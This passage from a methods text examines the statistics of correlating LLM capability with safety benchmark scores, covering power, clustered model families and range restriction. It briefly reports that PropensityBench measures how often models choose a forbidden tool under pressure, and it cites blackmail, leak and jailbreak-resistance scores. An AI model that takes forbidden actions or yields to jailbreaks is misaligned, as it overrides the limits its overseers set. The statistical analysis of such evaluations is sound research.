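One correlation with capability in the audit changed even more than the trade-off between the two safety scores. Specificity on R-Judge correlated with MMLU at 0.85 among the first nine models and at 0.16 among 20. Chance is a less convincing explanation here, because if the two scores were unrelated, a sample of nine models would give a correlation of at least 0.85, in either direction, less than 1% of the time. But that calculation assumes a random sample of models and a single coefficient chosen in advance. Neither assumption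 is safe for the first few models in a study that compares several scores in several ways.

### Power and claims of no relation

The power of a study is the probability that it will detect a relation of a given size, where detection means that the 95% interval excludes zero. For 80% power, the true correlation must lie 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors from zero on Fisher's scale:

$$\operatorname{artanh}(\theta) = \frac{1.96+0.84}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

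With 18 models, the right-hand side is 0.72 and θ is 0.62, the same minimum that Wang and colleagues give for their audit. In their simulations, the power to detect a correlation of 0.4 was only about 35%. They found no link between safety scores and success at ordinary tasks after adjusting for capability, but they write that this does not show there is none.

In a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, the smallest true correlation that a study can detect with 80% power is 0.73 with 12 models, 0.53 with 26 and 0.38 with 53. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with the same power takes about 85 models.

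*PropensityBench* makes a stronger claim from fewer models. It reports a correlation of about 0.10 between capability and safety and concludes that the two are largely decoupled. The benchmark tests whether models choose a forbidden tool when a permitted one keeps failing and pressure to finish the task rises. It has 5,874 tasks, but its results cover only 12 models. With r = 0.10 and n = 12, z is 0.10 and its standard error is 1/√9, or 0.33, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.50 to 0.64.

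More capable models could therefore be considerably safer or considerably less safe, and the study would often have obtained a coefficient near 0.10 in either case. The direction of the relationship is also unclear, because the text describes a correlation with safety, but the plot's caption appears to describe one with the propensity to misbehave. If the coefficient measures the correlation with misbehavior, the correlation with safety is −0.10, with an interval of −0.64 to 0.50.

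The uncertainty comes from the small number of models, not from imprecise measurement of each one. The share of scenarios in which a model chose the forbidden tool ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the standard deviation across three runs was at most 1.2 percentage points. Testing more scenarios would make each score more precise, but the correlation would still be calculated from only 12 models.

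To support a claim of no important relation, researchers can decide in advance how large a correlation would be important and check whether the whole confidence interval falls below that level. Under Ren and colleagues' 40% threshold, researchers who found a Pearson correlation of 0.10 would need about 40 independent models to bring the interval's upper limit below the threshold.

Low power also exaggerates the correlations that a study detects. With 18 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant. If the true value is 0.3, every significant positive result will overstate it by more than half. For the same reason, correlations that researchers pursue because they look large tend to shrink when more models are tested. In the audit, a capability-adjusted correlation between R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail or leaks fell from +0.41 with 18 models to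 +0.23 with 25. This was below the researchers' threshold of 0.30 for continuing, so they didn't run R-Judge on any more models.

### Sorting dozens of benchmarks

The intervals above apply to one correlation at a time. Suppose a study of 26 models correlates capability with 40 safety benchmarks, none of which is truly related to capability. Each correlation has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.39 in size and appearing significant, so the study will produce two false findings on average. If the benchmarks were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

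The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 40 tests and 26 models, it raises the correlation needed for significance from 0.39 to 0.59. The main findings of Ren and colleagues easily exceed this threshold, including the correlations for ETHICS, TruthfulQA and WMDP's biosecurity questions, which are all above 80% in absolute value. AdvGLUE++, the benchmark of perturbed text, falls short at 45.8%, as does the jailbreak method TAP at −42.8%. The evidence for these two correlations is too weak after the correction, but they may still be real, since Bonferroni further reduces statistical power.

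The study labels each benchmark by whether its correlation is above or below 0.40, so testing against zero is also not quite the right test. In a sample of 26 models, a benchmark with a true correlation of 0.55 has about a 19% chance of a sample correlation below 0.40, and one with a true correlation of 0.25 has about a 21% chance of a sample correlation above it. Among dozens of benchmarks, several of those near the cutoff are likely to be mislabeled, and the coefficients alone are not enough to identify them.

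Small samples also weaken comparisons between benchmarks. RuLES tests whether models follow rules in short text scenarios. Ren and colleagues found that capability had a 41.6% correlation with scores on its basic tests and a 16.1% correlation with scores on tests in which a user tries to trick the model into breaking a rule. They take these and similar results to suggest that strict rule-following improves with capability in easy scenarios but not in hard ones. If all 26 chat models took both tests, the confidence intervals are 0.02 to 0.70 and −0.24 to 0.52. The two z values differ by less than one standard error when treated as independent, so these two results give little support to the distinction between easy and hard scenarios.

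Some differences between correlations are large enough that chance is a poor explanation for them. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise made-up content, and its correlation with capability is 89.1% for dialogues but 18.4% for question answering. The two z values are 3.8 standard errors apart on the same assumption, a difference that would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for more than 300 comparisons.

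Studies of benchmark quality also commonly sort results by fixed cutoffs. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang et al., 2026) rates 15 capability benchmarks by how well each one's ranking of models agrees with the rankings from other benchmarks in its field. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It counts an average τ above 0.7 as high consistency and one below 0.4 as low.

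Qian and colleagues base their ratings on only 11 models. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring models in one ranking changes τ by 2/55, or 0.036. The mathematics benchmarks AMC and MATH-500 score 0.70, which is the cutoff, and the reading test DROP scores 0.71, so a single swap could change any of these ratings. For a τ of 0.70 between two benchmarks, the usual standard error on Fisher's scale, √(0.437/(n − 4)), gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.88, which covers parts of all three rating categories. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces this uncertainty only somewhat, because every comparison uses the same 11 models.

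### Principal components from few models

A capability score built by principal component analysis has sampling error of its own. The method always produces a first component, even when the scores are unrelated. In a small sample, some benchmarks will correlate by chance, and the first component will reflect those correlations.

Parallel analysis, devised by the psychologist John Horn, compares the components of a dataset with those of random data that has the same number of rows and columns. It keeps a component only if that component captures more variance than its counterpart usually does in the random data.

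Wang and colleagues applied the check to 18 models and five scores: R-Judge specificity, InjecAgent, AgentHarm, MMLU and GPQA. Each standardised score has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 5. When the researchers shuffled each score across the models to remove any real relation between the scores, the first component had a median variance of 1.71, or 34% of the total. The threshold for keeping a component was 2.18, or 44%. In the real data, the first component of the ranks captured 40.8%, so the analysis retained no components.

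The result depended on the correlation method and the models included. Using Pearson correlations instead of rank correlations raised the first component's share from 40.8% to 48.7%. In that version, AgentHarm had a weight of +0.33, opposite in sign to the other four scores. Without Meta's models, its weight changed to −0.10, the same sign as the others.

The weights are unstable when the first component does not stand out clearly from the rest. If λ₁ is the variance of the first component and λⱼ that of each later one, a large-sample approximation for the standard error of its direction, in radians, is

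$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\ge 2}\frac{\lambda_1\lambda_j}{(\lambda_1-\lambda_j)^2}}$$

The error grows as the variances approach one another, because the denominator shrinks. For the audit's ranks, λ₁ is 2.04 and the variances of the other four components sum to 2.96. The standard error is smallest when those four variances are equal, and even then it is about 26 degrees.

Ren and colleagues' capability score is estimated much more precisely. Their first component captures 70.8% of the variance in 12 benchmarks, so λ₁ is about 8.5 and the other 11 components share 3.5. If they share it equally, the standard error of the first component's direction is 7 or 8 degrees with 26 models, although related models would make the true figure larger. Wang and colleagues made no claim about underlying factors and used the plain average of MMLU and GPQA as their capability score, which has no weights to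 estimate.

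## Related models and clustered samples

The usual formulas for confidence intervals treat each model as an independent data point. If a researcher adds an exact copy of each of the hypothetical models A to E under a new name, the correlation stays at 0.88, but the sample doubles to ten models. Fisher's formula then gives a 95% interval of 0.55 to 0.97 instead of −0.03 to 0.99. The new interval excludes zero even though the copies add no information.

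Real samples contain models that are related but not identical. A developer often trains its models on overlapping text, with similar methods and safety data. Many models are also fine-tuned from the same base model, so they start from identical weights. If one model scores unusually high on a safety benchmark, related models probably will too.

### How alike related models are

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examine how much a developer can gain on a leaderboard by privately testing many variants of a model and submitting only the best. The gain is smaller when the variants are more alike, because near-identical variants offer few separate chances of a lucky score.

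One study used the answers of 395 models to 28,659 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. It identified 12 families of three to eight models, defining a family by a shared developer, base model and named series. It then estimated how strongly the scores of two models would correlate if the leaderboard drew a new set of questions. The average correlation within a family ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, with a median of 0.71. For models from different developers, the average was 0.50, or 0.60 for pairs with similar accuracy.

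Yang and Chen report the same pattern in a separate dataset from Kim, Garg and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In that dataset, the correlation was 0.78 between versions of a model from one organisation and about 0.48 between models built on different base models.

The similarity varies with the benchmark and the training method. The median correlation within families was 0.44 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 0.83 on TruthfulQA. Yang and Chen also trained several families of their own and scored them on MMLU and GSM8K. The median correlation was 0.42 to 0.58 in the families fine-tuned on example answers, and 0.81 in a family trained by preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Preference optimisation also changed the base model less.

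Even for a fixed set of models, the correlation depends on how researchers resample the test. In one family of five models, the median correlation was 0.46 when Yang and Chen resampled individual questions, but 0.92 when they resampled whole MMLU subjects.

These correlations are good evidence that related models share errors, but they cannot be used directly to correct a confidence interval for a correlation across models. That correction depends on whether models in the same family have similar overall scores, and two models can have difficulty with the same questions even if one scores 30 points higher overall.

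### How many independent models a sample is worth

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures that similarity. It is the share of the variance in scores that lies between families rather than within them:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The ICC is 1 when all members of a family have the same score, and 0 when two members of the same family are no more alike than two unrelated models. Capability and safety scores each have their own ICC.

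If the true correlation between capability and safety is zero, family resemblance multiplies the variance of r by approximately

$$1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC}_x\,\text{ICC}_y, \qquad m = \frac{\sum_f n_f^2}{n}$$

where x is capability, y is safety, n_f is the number of models in family f and n is the total number of models. The quantity m is the size of the family that an average model belongs to.

The formula follows from writing r as the average product of each model's standardised scores, x times y. The variance of the sum of these products has a term for every ordered pair of models:

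- A model paired with itself contributes 1, and there are n such pairs.
- Two different members of a family contribute ICCₓ × ICCᵧ, and there are Σn_f² − n such pairs.
- Two models from different families contribute nothing.

Dividing the total by n gives the formula. For the five copied models, m is 2 and both ICCs are 1, so the variance doubles. The effective sample size of the ten models is then 10/2 = 5, which matches the number of distinct models.

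The 26 chat models of Ren and colleagues come from eight developers, and eight of the models are from Qwen. If each developer counts as one family, m is about 4.6. Qwen contributes 8² = 64 to the sum of squares, more than half of the total. If both ICCs were 0.5, the variance would be 1 + 3.6 × 0.25 = 1.9 times as large, and the sample would be equivalent to about 14 independent models. If the 26 models were spread evenly over the eight developers, that number would be about 17.

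| ICC for capability | ICC for safety | Variance multiplied by | Equivalent number of independent models | Correlation needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any value | 1.0 | 26 | 0.39 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 14 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 8 | 0.71 |

The correlations of about 80% for ETHICS and TruthfulQA are significant even in the last row. The AdvGLUE++ correlation of 45.8% is significant only in the first two rows. If both ICCs were 0.5, a researcher who ignored model families and kept the 0.39 threshold would find a significant correlation between unrelated scores about one time in six, rather than one in twenty.

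An ICC of around 0.5 for safety is plausible. Wang and colleagues adjusted safety scores for capability and measured how much of the remaining variation lay between developers, using 33 models from the seven developers with at least three models each. After a correction for chance differences between small groups, the share was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail or leaks and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks. These shares are similar in meaning to ICCs, though not exactly the same. They also depend on which developers are included. Leaving out one developer at a time gave jailbreak shares between 0.41 and 0.69.

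Capability can have a much lower ICC, because developers often release models in a range of sizes. If every family runs from weak to strong, the family averages are close together and most of the variance is within families. Qwen's eight chat models have capability scores from −7.56 to 2.46, so the variance of their scores must be at least 7.2, compared with about 8.5 for the whole sample. If the other families were equally spread out, the ICC for capability would be at most about 0.15. Assuming an ICC of 0.5 for safety, the 26 models would then be equivalent to about 20 independent ones. The true figure is likely to be lower, because the other developers have fewer models and their scores probably cover less of the range.

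A small loss of information can still change a conclusion. The audit resampled individual models to get its interval of +0.03 to +0.60 for the correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance across 41 models. If models are grouped into families by developer, m is about 4.5. If the safety ICC is 0.57, a capability ICC of about 0.10 would then widen the interval enough to reach zero.

The formula assumes that capability and safety are unrelated within every family. If the relation is positive for some developers and negative for others, r will vary more from sample to sample than the formula predicts, even when the capability ICC is zero.

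### Correlations between and within families

Family structure can also change what a correlation means. In this hypothetical sample, each model has a capability score followed by a safety score.

| Family | Small model | Medium model | Large model | Family average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | (20, 50) | (30, 45) | (40, 40) | (30, 45) |
| L | (40, 65) | (50, 60) | (60, 55) | (50, 60) |
| M | (60, 80) | (70, 75) | (80, 70) | (70, 75) |

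Within each family, safety falls 5 points for every 10-point rise in capability, so the correlation is −1. The family averages lie exactly on a rising line, so the correlation between families is +1. Across all nine models, the correlation is 0.71.

The overall coefficient combines the relation between families with the relation within them. The products of the deviations from the overall means sum to 1,500. Differences between family averages contribute 1,800 and differences within families contribute −300. The between-family part outweighs the within-family part because the family averages are far apart. Differences between them account for 80% of the variance in capability and 90% of the variance in safety.

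A customer choosing among all nine models would correctly expect the more capable ones to be safer on the whole. But the same coefficient would mislead a developer deciding whether to replace its small model with its large one, because the larger model in every family is less safe.

Researchers can measure the correlation within families by subtracting each family's average from its members' scores and correlating what is left. They can also calculate a correlation for each family and average the results. The table gives the audit's six within-developer correlations and their averages, weighted by the number of models.

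| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Capability and jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | 30 | −0.14 | +0.26 |

The averages are close to the full-sample correlations of −0.16 and +0.34, so the audit shows no sign of a reversal like the one in families K, L and M. It could not rule one out, though, because even if capability and safety were unrelated within every developer, such an average would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.20. Qwen's results also suggest that there may be no single relation within a developer to estimate, since the correlation for the same five models is strongly negative on one safety measure and strongly positive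 on the other.

### Repeated scores from the same models

A sample can also look large because each model appears in it many times. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages, each paired with a country. One part of the benchmark measures the success rate of jailbreak prompts about local harms, such as a fraud based on South Korea's housing deposit system. Another part hides a cultural mistake in an ordinary request and measures how often the model notices it. For example, a user might plan to throw away leftover bread in Türkiye, where many people consider this disrespectful.

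Every model also answered 500 questions in each language from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, to test whether general language ability explained the results. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, accuracy correlated at −0.47 with the success of attacks and +0.84 with cultural sensitivity. Fewer successful attacks mean a safer model, so more accurate combinations tended to be safer on both measures.

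The 100 combinations come from only ten models, so each model contributes ten related data points. If all 100 were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation of −0.47 would be −0.61 to −0.30. With only ten independent data points, it would be −0.85 to +0.23. The correct interval is probably closer to the second, because most of the variation in attack success is between models. Average success rates range from 2.8% for Claude-4.5-Sonnet to 98.8% for Mistral-Large-3, but only from 34.5% to 57.0% across languages.

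Choi and colleagues then removed the averages for both models and languages. For model i in language j, the adjusted score is

$$y_{ij} - \bar{y}_{i\cdot} - \bar{y}_{\cdot j} + \bar{y}_{\cdot\cdot}$$

where the three averages are those of the model, the language and the whole table. The last term is added back because the first two subtractions remove the overall average twice. A correlation between adjusted scores measures whether a model is unusually safe in the languages in which it is unusually accurate.

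After this adjustment, the correlation with attack success went from −0.47 to −0.03, and the correlation with cultural sensitivity went from +0.84 to +0.23. The original coefficients therefore came mostly from overall differences between models or between languages. Choi and colleagues conclude that general language ability alone does not explain the differences in safety.

That conclusion is reasonable for differences between languages within a model. It is less well supported for differences between models, because the adjustment removes them whether or not capability causes them. If more capable models noticed more cultural mistakes in every language, subtracting each model's average would erase that relation. The adjustment also leaves mainly small differences, which are harder to measure. An accuracy near 86% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, while the average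 accuracies of the ten languages differ by less than 5 points.

Grouping can matter even when each model appears only once. Across the ten models, attack success and cultural sensitivity were correlated at −0.74. Choi and colleagues attribute this largely to the three models with downloadable weights, two of which did very badly on both tests. Among the seven closed models, the correlation was −0.27, but its interval runs from −0.85 to +0.61, so seven models are too few to establish that the relation is weaker among closed models.

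Even when a correlation is weak within one group of models, differences between groups may not explain all of the pooled correlation. *OMNIVCBENCH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open answers to questions about figures from cell biology. Across 11 models, scores in the two formats had a Spearman correlation of 0.96. The researchers caution that this partly reflects the gap between commercial and open models, and report a Pearson correlation of only 0.21 among the four commercial ones. But their published scores give a Spearman correlation of 0.96 among the seven open models, so the agreement within that group does not depend on the gap.

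### Resampling whole families

The cluster bootstrap changes the ordinary bootstrap in one respect: it draws families instead of single models.

1. Assign every model to a family.
2. Draw as many families as the sample contains, with replacement.
3. Include all the members of a family each time it is drawn.
4. Calculate the correlation across the resulting models.
5. Repeat and form the interval as in the ordinary bootstrap.

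Because related models enter or leave each resample together, the spread of the coefficients reflects the differences between families. The method doesn't require an estimate of the ICC, and it allows for relations that vary between families. Desai and colleagues used it for their 53 models, which they grouped into 31 families. They drew 5,000 resamples when testing whether a benchmark fits a different concept better than its own.

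With eight or nine families, the intervals tend to be too narrow. In the simplest case, an average across eight equally sized families, a 95% bootstrap interval is about 23% too short and contains the true value only about 89% of the time. With 31 families, it is about 6% too short. The problem can be worse for correlations and for families of unequal size. In the chat sample of Ren and colleagues, about a third of resamples would contain no Qwen models, while others would contain all eight of them two or three times.

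Wang and colleagues' models came from eight or nine developers, depending on the analysis, few enough to use every possible resample of developers instead of a random selection. Their largest association, after adjusting for capability, was +0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, across 19 models. Resampling the eight developers gave an interval of +0.17 to +0.97, wider than the roughly +0.34 to +0.90 given by a formula that treats the models as independent. The researchers describe the wider interval as a sensitivity check, not a calibrated test, which is appropriate for so few developers.

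A cluster bootstrap can give a narrower interval than an ordinary bootstrap. The same study found that, across 20 models from nine developers, capability correlated at +0.60 with success at ordinary tasks and at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail or leaks, a difference of about −1.00. Resampling single models gave an interval of −1.48 to −0.49, and resampling developers gave −1.49 to −0.59. The narrower interval could mean that models from the same developer happened to balance each other out, but it could also be because the cluster bootstrap tends to understate uncertainty with only nine developers.

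### Leaving out one family at a time

A simpler check is to remove each model family in turn and recalculate the correlation, which shows whether the result depends on a single developer's models. The table gives some of the audit's results.

| Scores compared | Models | Developers | Correlation | Range with one developer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge F1 and MMLU | 20 | 9 | +0.76 | +0.72 to +0.82 |
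| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | 20 | 9 | +0.16 | +0.04 to +0.32 |
| R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent | 21 | 9 | +0.30 | +0.03 to +0.48 |
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm | 18 | 8 | +0.02 | −0.22 to +0.39 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 19 | 8 | −0.33 | −0.51 to −0.23 |

The correlation between R-Judge's F1 score and MMLU hardly depends on any one developer's models. The near-zero correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm is much less stable.

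It is easy to mistake these ranges for confidence intervals. They are usually much narrower, because every recalculation keeps all but one of the original families. The jackknife converts the results into a standard error:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{F-1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\left(r_{(f)}-\bar{r}\right)^2}$$

where F is the number of families, r₍f₎ is the result without family f and r̄ is the average of those results.

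Wang and colleagues published all nine leave-one-developer-out results for the difference of −1.00 between the two capability correlations. They range from −1.16, without OpenAI, to −0.90, without Cohere. The jackknife standard error is 0.24. With nine developers, the multiplier for a 95% interval is about 2.31 (from the t distribution with eight degrees of freedom) instead of 1.96, which gives an interval of −1.55 to −0.45. This interval is about four times as wide as the range of the nine results and wider than the interval from resampling developers. It still excludes zero, so the difference is one of the audit's more secure findings for these developers.

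The jackknife can be unreliable with few families because it works best when removing one family changes the coefficient only slightly. Removing eight Qwen models from a sample of 26, for example, removes almost a third of the data. Neither calculation can account for a developer unlike any in the sample. If all seven developers in a study use similar safety training, every result will look stable, even though the correlation might not hold for an eighth developer that trains its models differently.

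### Choosing one model per family

Researchers can remove most of the dependence by keeping one model from each family. The ordinary formulas then apply, but the sample would shrink from 26 chat models to eight. With eight models, a correlation would need to reach about 0.70 to be significant, and the true correlation would have to be about 0.85 for the test to have 80% power.

The result also depends on which model is chosen from each developer. The 22 models in the original audit include six from OpenAI, three each from Meta, Qwen and Mistral, two each from DeepSeek and Amazon, and one each from Anthropic, Google and Cohere. There are 6 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 648 ways to choose one model from each developer. A researcher who picks a set after seeing the scores could probably find one that supports almost any conclusion. Fixing a rule in advance, such as using the newest model from each developer,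 prevents this. So does calculating the correlation for all 648 sets and reporting the median and the spread. But the sets share most of their models, and their spread doesn't measure the uncertainty from having only nine developers.

A rule such as keeping only "the largest model" from each group of related models also retains the models that are most alike in capability. It discards the small ones needed to see how safety changes across the capability range.

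It can also be unclear which models belong to the same family. The country-specific models that Choi and colleagues tested include two Indonesian models from the SahabatAI project, one built on Google's Gemma 2 and the other on Meta's Llama 3, and a Turkish model from WiroAI that uses the Gemma 2 architecture. Grouping by developer puts the two Indonesian models together, while grouping by base model separates them and probably places one with the Turkish model. When both groupings are defensible, researchers can run the analysis with each and see whether the conclusion changes.

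Models from different developers are not fully independent either. Yang and Chen's correlation of 0.50 between developers partly reflects questions that are hard for every model, but it may also reflect shared training data. If all developers train on much the same public text, or on outputs from the same few leading models, a sample with one model per developer still contains fewer independent data points than models.

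### Methods from evolutionary biology

Biologists have the same problem when they correlate traits across species. Ten species of mice and ten species of whales do not provide twenty independent observations about body size and lifespan, because each group inherited many traits from a common ancestor. In 1985, Joseph Felsenstein proposed a method called independent contrasts, which uses the evolutionary tree to compare relatives with each other instead of treating species as separate data points.

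1. Take two species that are each other's closest relatives and subtract one's traits from the other's.
2. Divide each difference by the square root of the total length of the branches that separate the two species, since longer separation allows larger differences.
3. Replace the pair with an estimate of their common ancestor's traits.
4. Repeat until the whole tree has been used, then correlate the standardised differences.

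A tree with n species produces n − 1 contrasts. The contrasts are independent if traits change randomly along the branches, with a variance proportional to branch length. For AI models, the tree would run from base models to their fine-tuned versions.

An equivalent method, generalised least squares, gives less weight to comparisons in which many models share the same history. Suppose that families K, L and M have three members each, and that related models have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The method then gives differences between family averages a quarter of the weight of differences within families, so the sum of products becomes −300 + 1,800/4 = 150. When the sums of squares are reweighted in the same way, the correlation between capability and safety scores falls from 0.71 to 0.20. If related models have a correlation of 0.75 instead, the between-family weight falls to a tenth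 and the correlation between scores becomes −0.25.

The sign of the answer therefore depends on an assumption about how closely the models are related. Biologists can often estimate branch lengths from DNA and fossils, but AI models have no established equivalent, and developers of closed models seldom disclose enough about training to reconstruct a tree. Researchers could in principle estimate the resemblance from the scores themselves, but with eight or nine families the estimate would be very imprecise.

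A tree may also be the wrong structure, because a model can have more than one ancestor. Developers can merge the weights of two models, or train one model on the output of another company's model. Safety scores are also unlikely to drift randomly, because developers train their models to raise them. One new round of safety training could move a model's scores further from its predecessor's than years of gradual change would.

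These methods still help when the ancestry is known and the tree has many branches, as in a large collection of public fine-tunes, but they cannot make up for a shortage of developers. With eight developers, the deepest part of the tree provides seven contrasts, however many models each developer has released. Multilevel regression, which estimates the relations within and between families at the same time, has the same limitation.

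## Restricted range and the choice of models

The 26 chat models that Ren and colleagues tested range from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to Mixtral 8x22B. A customer with a demanding task would consider only the strongest and want to know whether capability predicts safety within that group. Range restriction will usually make the correlation weaker there than across all 26 models, even if each extra point of capability brings the same average gain in safety.

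### How a narrow range shrinks a correlation

Suppose that a model's safety score is a constant, plus b times its capability score, plus a deviation that reflects everything else, such as safety training. The variance of the safety scores then has two parts: b²s_x² from differences in capability and s_e² from the other deviations. The squared correlation is the share that comes from capability:

$$r^2 = \frac{b^2 s_x^2}{b^2 s_x^2 + s_e^2}$$

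Keeping only the models in a narrow band of capability doesn't change b or s_e², but it reduces the standard deviation of capability from s_x to u·s_x, where u is the ratio of the restricted standard deviation to the full one. Capability therefore accounts for less of the variance in safety, and the correlation becomes

$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

The published capability scores of all 26 chat models have a standard deviation of 3.03. The top eight, from Yi 34B Chat at 1.73 to Mixtral 8x22B Instruct at 4.85, have a standard deviation of 1.06, so u, the ratio of the two, is 0.35. A correlation of 0.80 across all the models should fall to 0.28/√(0.36 + 0.08), or 0.42, among the top eight.

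The table repeats the calculation for other parts of the sample and for a weaker correlation.

| Models kept | Standard deviation of capability | u | Expected r if it is 0.80 across all 26 | Expected r if it is 0.40 across all 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 3.03 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| All but the weakest | 2.66 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Weaker 13 | 2.22 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Stronger 13 | 1.43 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
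| Top eight | 1.06 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

In this example, the relation between capability and safety is the same in both halves by construction. The correlation is lower in the stronger half (0.53) than in the weaker half (0.70) because the stronger models have more similar capability scores. A researcher who found these correlations might wrongly conclude that safety depends less on capability in advanced models.

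Restriction also compounds the problem of small samples. With eight models, a true correlation of 0.42 would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in six. Restriction also makes a fixed cutoff harder to reach. A safety benchmark would need a correlation of about 0.78 across all 26 models to reach the 40% line among the top eight.

The slope is a better statistic for comparing capability ranges, because selecting models by capability doesn't change it on average. But it is harder to estimate from a narrower range, and its standard error would be about five times as large for the top eight models as for the whole sample.

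### When to correct for restriction

Solving the formula for r gives an estimate of what the correlation would be over the full range:

$$r = \frac{r'}{\sqrt{r'^2+u^2(1-r'^2)}}$$

Psychologists use this correction, one of several named after Robert Thorndike, when they have job or exam results only for the applicants who were accepted. It relies on four conditions:

- Safety rises or falls with capability along a straight line.
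- Safety scores are equally spread around that line at every level of capability.
- Capability alone determines which models enter the restricted sample.
- The coefficient is a Pearson correlation. Rank correlations shrink too, but the formula is only a rough guide to how much.

The correction can still help when these conditions hold only approximately. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* notes that corrected correlations are generally less biased than uncorrected ones, even under a wide range of violations, and that the correction is more accurate when selection keeps more of the population and when the correlation is stronger.

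A less biased estimate can still be very imprecise. For a correlation of 0.42 among eight independent models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.40 to 0.87. Correcting the estimate and both ends of the interval with u = 0.35 gives 0.80, with an interval of −0.78 to 0.98. Even after correction, the data are compatible with almost any correlation, from strongly negative to nearly perfect positive.

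The correction also depends on the population the researcher has in mind. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* objects that corrected correlations between IQ and job performance require accurate variances for both the sample and the population, and that the right population is hard to identify. For AI models, the population could be every model ever released or only the models a company might use. Correcting a correlation of 0.42 among the top eight gives 0.80 if the population is the 26 chat models and 0.53 if it is the stronger 13.

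The two standard deviations must also be on the same scale. Standardising the benchmarks again within the top eight gives each benchmark a standard deviation of 1, which hides the restriction.

Selection on several variables needs a different correction. Medical schools, for example, may admit applicants on both school grades and an admission test, so *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* uses a multivariate method that starts from the variances and covariances of all applicants. Researchers seldom have equivalent data for AI models, because a model may enter a study for its capability, price, popularity or public availability.

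### Very weak models

The opposite error is to include such a wide range of models that any two tests seem correlated. Suppose 20 strong models average 70 points on each of two tests, with a standard deviation of 5 on each and no correlation between them. Adding five weak models that average 50 points on each test, with the same standard deviation and again no correlation, raises the Pearson correlation to about 0.72. The Spearman correlation rises less, to about 0.48, if every weak model ranks below every strong one on both tests. Both coefficients now mainly reflect the difference between the two groups.

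The weakest chat model in Ren and colleagues' sample accounts for a quarter of the variance in capability scores, and the five weakest account for just over half. Using ranks instead of raw scores, as the study does, lowers these shares to 11% and 38%. The weak models still have a large influence on the correlation, even though they add little information about leading models, which are the subject of the question.

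Differences in model size explain part of the agreement between the subtasks of BBH, a set of reasoning tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average Spearman correlation of 0.64 between subtasks, and a still moderate 0.48 after subtracting the score that a fitted curve predicts from each model's number of parameters. The 0.64 figure is the relevant one for a claim about models of all sizes.

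### Matching the models to the claim

The best range depends on what the correlation is supposed to show.

| Claim | Suitable model sample |
|---|---|
| The more capable of several leading models is probably safer | The leading models that the buyer is considering |
| Large models tend to be safer than small ones | Small, medium and large models |
| A safety benchmark ranks models much as capability tests do | A wide range, with separate results for narrower bands |
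| Models stronger than any tested so far will be safer | No existing sample covers this range, so the claim is an extrapolation |

*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts how the psychologist Cyril Burt criticised the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging an entrance exam by how well it predicts the order of the students it admitted. An exam may separate suitable from unsuitable applicants very well and still be poor at predicting which admitted student will come top. Similarly, a low correlation between safety and capability scores among leading models doesn't show that the safety benchmark is unrelated to capability across a wider range of models.

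A high correlation across a wide range of capability can also be of little use to a buyer, because models with similar capability can still differ widely in safety. Wang and colleagues found such a difference between o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 in their audit.

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) introduced BenchBench for testing agreement between benchmarks. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that conclusions about agreement depend on choices in the analysis. Because of range restriction, the choice of models is one of these. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.90 across the 26 chat models, their expected correlation among the top eight is only 0.59, so one researcher could report close agreement and another only moderate agreement.

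### Ceilings and floors

Safety scores can have a restricted range even when capability varies widely. If a test is so easy that many models get a perfect score, it cannot show which of them is safest. A test that nearly every model fails has the same problem.

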